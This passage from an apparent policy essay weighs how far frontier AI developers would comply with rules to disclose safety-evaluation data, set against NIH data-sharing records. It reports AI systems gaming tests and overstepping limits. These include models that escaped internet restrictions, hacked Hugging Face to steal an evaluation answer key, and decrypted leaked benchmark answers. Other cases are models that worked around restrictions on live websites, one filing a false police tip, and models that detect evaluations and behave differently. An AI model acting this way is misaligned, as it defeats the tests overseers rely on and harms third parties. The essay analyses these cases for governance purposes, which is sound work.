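Outside evaluators can have too little time, too. Charnock and colleagues mention in their January 2026 paper on outside access that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That did not necessarily breach the EU code, which only recommends 20 business days. But outsiders who get a few days will probably produce limited findings, even if the company publishes all of them.

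### Eleven months of legal duties

It isn't yet possible to calculate a compliance rate from the legal record, because the record is short and too little of it is public. SB 53 has applied for only about 11 months, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules for about four months.

The public can check whether large developers have published the frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic issued a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The leading developers seem to have done what was easiest to check, although the institute complains that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds and independent audits.

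Outsiders can't check whether developers have submitted their confidential filings. These include the full Model Reports owed to the EU regulator and the summaries of risks from internal models owed to California under SB 53. A large developer on SB 53's default schedule would by now have owed about three of these summaries.

California is also still working out what compliance means. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the state as just beginning implementation. The choices it faces include which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. Until the state decides how much detail it expects, it is hard to say whether a vague framework breaks the law.

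In an early public allegation in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said that the model had reached this risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said the model's safety report clarified when the safeguards applied.

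This is a watchdog's accusation, not a state finding, and it concerns missing safeguards more than missing results. It also shows how disclosure can expose a company to criticism. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's framework only because both were partly public, and OpenAI based its defence on the framework's unclear wording. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vaguer ones.

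### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious test of disclosure so far involved an event that SB 53 apparently did not cover. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a 4 August letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) described a several-day hack in which an AI agent tried to steal an answer key to cheat on its own safety evaluation.

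This is an argument for sharing transcripts. If nobody had noticed the theft of the answer key, it could have raised the model's score, and OpenAI could have published that score in good faith. Readers of the system card would have had no way to detect the problem.

OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar events days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which adds that the Hugging Face incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the same gap. California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but it defines those incidents narrowly. The definition covers, for example, deaths or injuries from loss of control,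 and models that deceive their developers to escape their controls. Kodama and Chen note an exception for deceptive behaviour in tests designed to provoke it.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, it said the law should go further (Fortune, 2026). An expert told Fortune that a stricter law might also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors.

States acted without waiting for a new law. The coalition that wrote to OpenAI said the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued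 on 15 November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

The lawsuit shouldn't be counted as a breach of disclosure rules. According to the office's summary, the main complaint is about how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public about its safety, and a court has yet to decide whether the state is right. The lawsuit is still important because a subpoena can force a company to hand over internal records that no disclosure rule requires it to release. A company that publishes only summaries may have to produce the transcripts after something goes wrong.

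### Disclosures that no rule seems to have required

Anthropic made another embarrassing disclosure in October 2026, when *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that the company's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

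In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and a report in The Business Times.

The police complaint combines two kinds of delay. A company can be slow to notice what its model did, or slow to tell anyone once it has noticed. Only the second is a failure to disclose, although both keep the people affected waiting. Legal deadlines don't solve the problem of slow detection. SB 53's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that took two months to notice a reportable incident and reported it the next day would still be on time.

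Anthropic's account is good evidence that a developer will sometimes publish results that make it look bad, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic investigated itself and decided what to report, and only someone with access to its logs could tell whether it left anything out. Other companies may have found nothing similar because their models behaved better or they did not look as hard.

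### Letting assessors inside

In 2026 some developers went further and let embedded assessors, outside evaluators with staff-like access, work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In July and August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

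The evaluators who visited OpenAI had much more limited access than "staff-like access" suggests. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The transcripts were of limited use because the evaluators had only six days to read them. There was so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

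The heads of both companies then made public promises. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without making a specific promise.

Both companies had announced agreements by mid-November. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said that six METR staff had received employee-like access, and it compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

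The terms differ in ways that could affect what the public learns:

- **Redaction.** Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports, while OpenAI can redact confidential information from its assessors' reports.
- **Delay.** OpenAI can ask its assessors to postpone publication.
- **Publication.** Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, each within an agreed scope.

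Almost everything inside an AI company is confidential in some sense, so OpenAI's right to redact could be broad or narrow depending on how the company applies it. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the developer a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions, so a reader who sees "material redaction" would at least know that something important is missing. They also recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every three months.

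These agreements are a change from 2025, when no company's framework promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. They are also two specific promises that the companies acted on within months, though no law required them to. But the agreements give access to the evaluators, so the public will benefit only from what the evaluators publish. Two companies are also too few to show what a developer with more to hide would do.

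### Applying the five tests

The five tests of an honoured promise show where the developers' record is strongest and where evidence is missing altogether.

| Test | Voluntary promises | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | Mostly summaries; no company in the 2025 assessment promised not to interfere with outside findings | Summaries for the public; methods and a few samples for the EU regulator |
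| Delivered | 12 of 20 companies had a Seoul framework; 5 of 16 had reported safety evaluations by the end of 2024 | Leading developers have published frameworks; no public count of confidential filings |
| On time | xAI released Grok 4 without a model card; many promises had no clear date | Unknown for confidential filings |
| Complete | Outsiders can't tell without a list of the tests each company ran | Same problem; Illinois's auditors may help from 2028 |
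| Usable | Usually not, because published methods are too thin to reproduce the tests | Public summaries need not be detailed enough to reproduce a test |

The two rates in the table shouldn't be averaged, because the first measures whether companies published a policy and the second whether they published results. Both rates also include companies that do not build frontier models. Among the leading developers alone, the rates are much higher, at seven of seven for frameworks and five of six for safety evaluations. Those figures are more relevant to a forecast about frontier developers, but they cover very few companies and don't measure the quality of what the companies published.

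The row on completeness has the least evidence. Nobody has checked a developer's system cards against a full list of the tests it ran, so nobody can tell from the public record how often companies leave out bad results. The assessments described here found missing documents, missing methods and vague promises. None found a safety evaluation that a company had run, promised to disclose and then deliberately withheld, but they would probably have missed one because they relied mainly on public documents and companies' own answers. An assessor embedded in the company who could compare internal test records with the published report would be much more likely to find one.

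## Where does the comparison between grant holders and AI developers fail?

No AI developer has faced a rule like the one drafted above, with its advance register, full deposit by release day and weekly fines of 0.1% of revenue, so any forecast of compliance has to rely on evidence from other settings. Developers differ from NIH grant holders in at least seven relevant ways. Some of these differences make developers more likely to comply than the NIH record suggests, some make them less likely, and one affects whether the data would be very informative even if developers shared them.

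### Losing a grant and paying a fine

NIH pays the people it regulates. According to GAO, it gave outside researchers about $38 billion in fiscal year 2022. That averages roughly $15 million for each of its 2,500 or so institutions, or $880,000 for each of its 43,000 lead researchers. The money is distributed very unevenly, but many laboratories could not survive without it.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is close to that $880,000, but it is trivial for a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), so the company took in $1 million about every eight minutes. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).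 Anthropic took in that amount about every 78 minutes. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) credits the fine with "some enforcement leverage" but argues that accountability also requires the capacity to investigate and to impose consequences that matter.

Like the trial sponsors discussed earlier, an AI developer gains by withholding a result if the benefit exceeds the expected fine plus the expected damage to reputation. Suppose sharing the transcripts of a failed test would delay a release and cost a company of Anthropic's size 1% of one quarter's revenue, or $170 million. Suppose also that its annual revenue is four times the quarterly figure, or $68 billion. The table leaves out reputation and shows how likely a fine would have to be to make withholding unprofitable.

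| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| California; first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| Later violations in New York or Illinois | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU, at 3% of turnover | $2.04 billion | About 8% |
| Draft requirement, ten weeks late | $680 million | 25% |

The $170 million is an invented figure, and the EU figure depends on which year's turnover the regulator uses. Anthropic has grown so fast that its revenue in an earlier year might be half as much or less, which would at least double the 8%. A California prosecutor might count 30 missing tests as 30 violations, but the total fine of $30 million would still be far below $170 million. The state fines could deter simple neglect. If a company saves only $50,000 of staff time by not reporting, a 5% chance of California's fine is enough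 to make reporting worthwhile.

For a damaging result, then, the state laws depend almost entirely on reputation, and a company's reputation suffers only if somebody finds out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which is mostly about data-protection law, includes the chance of detection in its version of the condition. A firm complies only if k < ρ(F + L), where ρ is the probability of detection, F is the penalty, k seems to be the cost of complying, and L seems to be the other losses that follow detection. Doubling ρ therefore increases the right-hand side more than doubling F does. If k is $170 million and F is California's fine, a 10% chance of detection would deter the company only if L were about $1.7 billion. At 50%, L would need to be about $340 million.

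NIH has more leverage over grant holders than a state has over AI developers, but it has seldom used it to enforce data sharing, partly to avoid punishing a whole university for one researcher's lapse. A fine on an AI company falls on the organisation that made the decision, so a regulator has less reason to hesitate. NIH also loses much of its leverage when a grant ends, whereas a state keeps its power over a company for as long as the company does business there. Both differences make developers more likely to comply, but neither makes up for the small size of the fine, which equals eight minutes of revenue.

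A government that could keep a model off the market would have more leverage than NIH has ever had. The MONITOR Act would create a similar power, but the three state laws don't include one.

### A handful of companies

NIH oversees tens of thousands of people and will never audit most of them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line reading of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, counts roughly five frontier labs. Private assessors make sense when a government has too many assessments to carry out itself, as Khan points out, but it could assess five companies directly. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates models, or about $20 million per developer. The same sum divided among NIH's lead researchers would be about $2,300 each.

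Closer attention should raise compliance. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in those 8. The chance of catching any particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit, and 1 − (1 − 0.32)³, or 69%, over three annual audits. Three years is too long to wait to find a fault in a frontier model, but a regulator with only a few companies to watch could inspect all 20 controls and have an 80% chance of catching the fault in the first year.

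The main limit may be expertise rather than money. Khan warns that the necessary experts are scarce, that AI companies pay them more than a government can, and that an agency recruiting from those companies needs rules against conflicts of interest. An agency that depends on five companies for its staff and methods could also come to defer to them.

The small number of developers also makes a compliance rate nearly useless as a forecast. If six developers are subject to a rule, one refusal lowers the rate by 17 percentage points. Even if all six complied, that would be little evidence of a high underlying chance of compliance, because six developers with only a 61% chance each would all comply about 5% of the time.

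The companies won't decide independently either, because they watch each other, employ each other's former staff and compete for the same customers. Suppose each of six companies has an 80% chance of complying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six comply is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If they all do whatever the first one does, the chance that all six comply is 80%, and the chance that none do is 20%. The expected compliance rate is 80% in both cases.

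The second possibility is probably closer to the truth, at least for disclosures that could hurt sales. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes compliance among firms as a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one good and one bad, and argues that a law can remove the bad one. The law might not do so if one large company defied it without penalty. But all six companies would hear about the first serious fine the day it was announced, whereas the other 42,999 researchers may never learn that NIH has put a condition on one researcher's grant.

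AI developers are also harder to anonymise than grant holders because there are fewer of them. According to AGORA, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on safety incidents from January 2027, using anonymised and combined information. If only two companies had incidents, the office might struggle to report anything useful without identifying them.

### Tests that nobody else knows about

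Outsiders can tell from a published paper that data exist, and from a trial's registration when its results are due, but an internal safety test may leave no public trace. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), users of Microsoft's new Bing Chat found in February 2023 that it sometimes turned deceptive or aggressive, and Microsoft never published a report on the incident. Those users had seen the behaviour, so people could at least complain about the missing report, but an unreleased model has no public users who could notice a problem.

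Even outside evaluators working inside a company can get incomplete records. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had to ask for a more comprehensive set of transcripts because the material they first received had limitations. There is no suggestion that OpenAI was hiding anything. But the evaluators knew enough to ask for more, and someone who downloads a deposit from a repository usually wouldn't.

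The draft requirement would partly address this by making developers register tests in advance. An auditor could compare the register with the deposits, and perhaps with the company's computing logs. Without a register, the auditor in the earlier example has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in 20 known controls, but almost no chance of spotting a twenty-first control that isn't on the list.

Registration does not address tests a company decides not to run. Under the draft, a developer that ran no safety evaluations would fully comply because it would have nothing to deposit, while a developer that ran 40 and lost the transcripts of one of them would be in breach.

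NIH grant holders can refuse to share data, but they can hardly avoid collecting them, because NIH is paying for the research and their careers depend on the results. An AI company, however, can release a model without knowing what a safety test would show, and may find it convenient not to know. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises research showing that people avoid information that would create an obligation. In experiments where one person divides money with another, participants have also used uncertainty about the consequences as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair.

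A disclosure rule can strengthen that temptation, because a bad result can hurt a developer more when it has to be disclosed. In the chemistry example, a company that expects outsiders to read every transcript might replace its 200 practical questions with 50 easy ones from a textbook, or skip the topic. No study seems to have measured whether AI developers have done this, and laboratory games played for small sums are only suggestive evidence of how large companies behave. Developers also have other reasons to test, because they need to know what their product can do, business customers ask about it, and EU law requires evaluations.

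California's law offers less protection. It "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. For the draft to work, the regulator would need to choose a minimum list of tests and update it as models change. Otherwise this difference lowers real compliance, and the official compliance rate would not show it.

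### What a bad result costs

An unfavorable evaluation can harm a developer far more than a flawed dataset harms a scientist, for example by delaying a release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that companies will be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. Disclosure can also help people who want to sue the developer. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, a bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

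Some evidence suggests that these costs are real. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had slowed its model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", though most of that cost presumably came from the incident itself rather than from telling people about it.

Drug companies posted required summaries of trial results despite the high stakes, but they were less willing to promise to share patients' data. AI developers seem likely to make the same distinction. A developer that would publish a disappointing score on time might still resist sharing the transcripts that explain it.

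A developer could have a high overall compliance rate while withholding its worst results. If it runs 40 evaluations, deposits the 37 reassuring ones and withholds the three that went badly, it has complied 92.5% of the time, but the missing files could be the only ones that show a safety problem. Missing biomedical data are more mixed, because scientists lose, forget and neglect datasets regardless of what they contain.

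Charnock and colleagues point out that under a voluntary system, companies that accept scrutiny face legal and reputational risks that others avoid by refusing. These risks should therefore reduce compliance less under a binding rule like the draft than under today's voluntary promises.

### The files already exist

Much of the difficulty in sharing biomedical data is the ordinary work of preparing files. An AI developer's testing software normally records the prompt, the answer and the score as it runs, so the main task left is redaction. A company with billions in revenue can afford to hire someone for that. This difference makes compliance more likely, and outsiders would be right to doubt a large developer that said it could not prepare its item-level results in time.

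But some of the work moves to the reader. If the company in the chemistry example runs each of its 200 questions ten times, it produces 2,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, one expert would need about 333 hours to read them. That is more than eight working weeks, about twice the 20 business days that the EU code recommends for outside evaluation. Tests of agents can produce far longer records, as METR and Redwood found at OpenAI.

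A company could deliver everything on time but in such volume that assessors can't find what matters. NIH researchers have the opposite problem of providing too little explanation, because even a small dataset is unusable if it is badly labelled. The draft should probably require an index and a common file format, which would take a developer little work and save the assessors weeks.

### Patients' privacy, dangerous answers and leaked tests

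Grant holders can cite patients' privacy as a reason not to share data, while AI developers can cite dangerous content and the leakage of test questions. Leakage is a real problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure facts on the web. The test's answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, where a model taking the test could find them. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Encryption that would stop a casual reader from reading a published test may therefore not stop the model being tested.

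Redaction also works less well for dangerous content than for privacy. A researcher can often delete names and addresses from heart trial data and leave the measurements intact. In an AI safety test about chemical weapons, the dangerous passage may be the model's whole answer, and an assessor who can't read it can't check whether it was graded correctly. The need for secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold transcripts from the public, but not from a vetted assessor.

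Other fields have solved similar problems. According to Charnock and colleagues, lawyers in patent cases inspect a rival's source code on secured computers at the opposing counsel's offices, where they can't make copies and someone logs each visit. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period before an assessor can join a competitor. Some US bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

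The more worrying difference is that an AI company would judge for itself which passages are hazardous. An ethics board or a patient's consent form usually limits what a medical researcher can share, and neither depends on whether the results were flattering. Khan criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework on this point. It would let a developer redact material on grounds of security, trade secrets and proprietary information, which Khan calls "categories broad enough to absorb almost anything". The proposed annual audit would check whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether the redactions were justified. Khan proposes that developers file an unredacted version with the regulator and that someone rule on disputed redactions.

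The draft is narrower because it excludes trade secrets, but it would still need that referee. Without one, the secrecy grounds would lead developers to share less data while still complying on paper.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas a blood sample gives the same reading whether or not the laboratory plans to publish it. A developer could therefore share every transcript honestly and still mislead readers about how the model behaves outside tests.

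*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) compares this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Regulators could have had complete, accurate records of those tests without learning how much the cars emitted on the road. However, Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat, whereas a model might adjust its behaviour without anyone at the developer intending it.

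Models already recognise many tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. An outsider who searched the transcripts for signs that the model suspected a test would therefore find few, and fewer than with the previous model.

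Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses these figures and complains that the system card barely estimates how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. Outsiders couldn't work this out from the draft's deposit either, because it doesn't include the internal readings.

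Two small bodies of evidence point in opposite directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

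Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found at OpenAI that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective changed its performance substantially, and telling it a wrong one changed its performance in the opposite direction. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

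The two results may be compatible, since peralice added a line describing what the benchmark measured, which comes close to naming the objective. If they are, the same model could look safer than it is in one test and more dangerous than it is in another, and readers of the transcripts couldn't correct for the error without knowing how the model interpreted the test's purpose.

Developers can partly address the problem of models recognising tests by making the tests look more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, reports that models classified conversations as tests about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. The method also predicted real misbehaviour better than the comparison methods when the rate of misbehaviour had changed by at least half. A good disclosure rule would require developers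 to share this kind of comparison between tests and real use along with the transcripts.

If a model behaves well whenever it notices a test, its developer has no obvious reason to break a data-sharing rule. Compliance might even be easier, since the developer has less to fear from sharing the results, but the shared data would be less useful.

### The direction of each difference

The table compares a frontier developer under the draft requirement with an NIH grant holder who has an equally clear duty to share.

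| Difference | Likely effect on compliance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Lower if fines stay at state levels; higher if a regulator can block sales | Deposits of papers rose when NIH held back money; the size of the AI fines is known, but not how often states will use them |
| Numbers | Higher, because a regulator can check every company; any rate is unstable | Mostly arithmetic; nobody has tested it in AI |
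| Visibility | Lower, especially for tests never registered or never run | Good on the value of trial registers; indirect on unrun tests |
| Stakes | Lower for bad results, with little effect on the rest | Drug companies posted required summaries but promised less data |
| Effort | Higher for delivery, though readers may struggle to use the files | Surveys of researchers; two short assessments inside AI companies |
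| Secrecy | Lower for public release; little effect on vetted access if someone checks redactions | Known leaks of test answers; secure inspection in other fields |
| Meaning | No clear effect, but the data are worth less | Recent experiments that point in different directions |

Which differences matter most depends on what the developer has to hand over, so counting the rows would not give an overall answer. Low effort and close monitoring matter most for routine scores and item results. For transcripts of a test that went badly, what the developer could lose by sharing them probably outweighs both.

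### Would AI companies do worse than scientists?

A pessimist can make a strong argument from the NIH record that we shouldn't expect AI companies to share more readily than scientists did. Authors sent data for 7% of the papers that offered them on request. Repositories held data for 19% of the trials whose authors had named one, and nearly 30% of trial results that were very likely due by law were missing. Most of the people behind these figures had modest reasons to withhold data, and many depended on a funder that could have stopped their money. AI companies have far more to lose, with billions of dollars at stake. They also face smaller penalties relative to their income and can hide the fact that a test took place.

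Much of the evidence suggests that people failed to share data through neglect, whereas the pessimist's argument assumes they had a motive to withhold it. Sponsors posted trial results within weeks of a warning letter, researchers had lost files or changed jobs, and staff at the Ohio hospital lacked time and help. These problems should be less common at a company that has a compliance department and whose computers have already recorded the data. Drug companies' better record on trial results supports this. The objection is convincing for summaries and fairly convincing for item results. The pessimist's argument still mostly holds for damaging transcripts, because a company is unlikely to forget about them.

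The opposite view is that the NIH record is no help in predicting what AI developers would do. NIH's rules apply to tens of thousands of individuals, while the draft would apply to about six corporations whose chief executives can settle the matter in one meeting. The data, the penalties and the reasons for secrecy also differ. Developers have their own record, and a forecaster who wants to know what Anthropic or xAI will do should study that instead. On this view, adding biomedical statistics makes a guess look more scientific without making it more accurate.

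That is a valid objection to borrowing percentages, but the developers' own record is almost entirely about frameworks, system cards and a few invited assessors. No law has ever made a developer hand over all its transcripts, so that record provides little evidence about the most important part of the draft. The biomedical evidence also comes from a wide range of groups, including university scientists, drug companies and NIH's own staff, under rules set by funders, journals and Congress. A pattern that appears in most of these groups is less likely to be peculiar to academia.

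### Why 16.4% is not a probability

A group's rate is a sensible probability for a new case only if that case resembles a random draw from the group. An AI developer does not resemble a randomly chosen biomedical paper, so we cannot conclude from the 16.4% of NIH-funded papers with detectable open data that a developer has a 16.4% chance of sharing its evaluation data. The 16.4% was also not a compliance rate, even for the papers.

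Other figures from the biomedical record are just as available, and they give completely different forecasts.

| Rate | What it measured | Expected compliers among six developers |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | Articles whose authors sent data they had offered on request | 0.4 |
| 16.4% | NIH-funded papers with detected open data | 1.0 |
| 49% | NIH-funded trials that reported results on time | 2.9 |
| 70% | Trials very likely covered by the law that had posted results | 4.2 |
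| 82% | NIH-funded papers deposited after the funding penalty | 4.9 |

The choice of which row of the table to use determines the answer. The bottom rows seem more relevant because they concern firm requirements, but they cover finished papers and summaries, which are easier to share than transcripts.

A relationship is a claim about how the rate changes with something else, for example that sharing rises when an outside archive holds the data. It can hold in a new group even if the starting rate there is quite different, provided that whatever caused it is also present there.

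The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI developers than its direction. In the comparison of heart and cancer trials, the odds of sharing were 6.4 times higher at the institute with a central repository. If AI developers would otherwise share a type of data 10% of the time, that ratio would raise the rate to 42%; if they would share it 50% of the time, the rate would rise to 86%. The stricter count of the heart trials gave a ratio of about 3, which would raise the rates to 25% and 75% instead. Even if the relationship holds fully for AI developers, predicting how often they would share requires a starting rate from AI, and nobody has one for transcripts.

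Three relationships from the biomedical record look likely to hold for developers.

Researchers shared less data than they promised when they got credit for the promise before doing the work. An AI developer likewise gets much of the credit for openness when it announces a policy or releases a model. Sharing safety evaluation data takes less work than sharing medical data, which should narrow the gap between what is promised and what is shared, but a bad result gives the company a new reason to back out after the announcement.

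When a central archive holds the data, the people who produced it no longer decide who gets access, and outsiders can see what is missing. Both advantages would apply to AI, perhaps more strongly, because a developer may have commercial reasons to refuse a particular critic. But an archive can't reveal a test that the developer never registered.

NIH's automatic penalty for missing papers was credible, while FDA's fines, which it never imposed, were not. AI developers will also have reason to ask whether a penalty would be enforced, and they can calculate how many minutes of revenue would cover it. A regulator overseeing six companies could show that its penalties are real by enforcing one, but if it let the first clear breach go unpunished, the other five companies would know.
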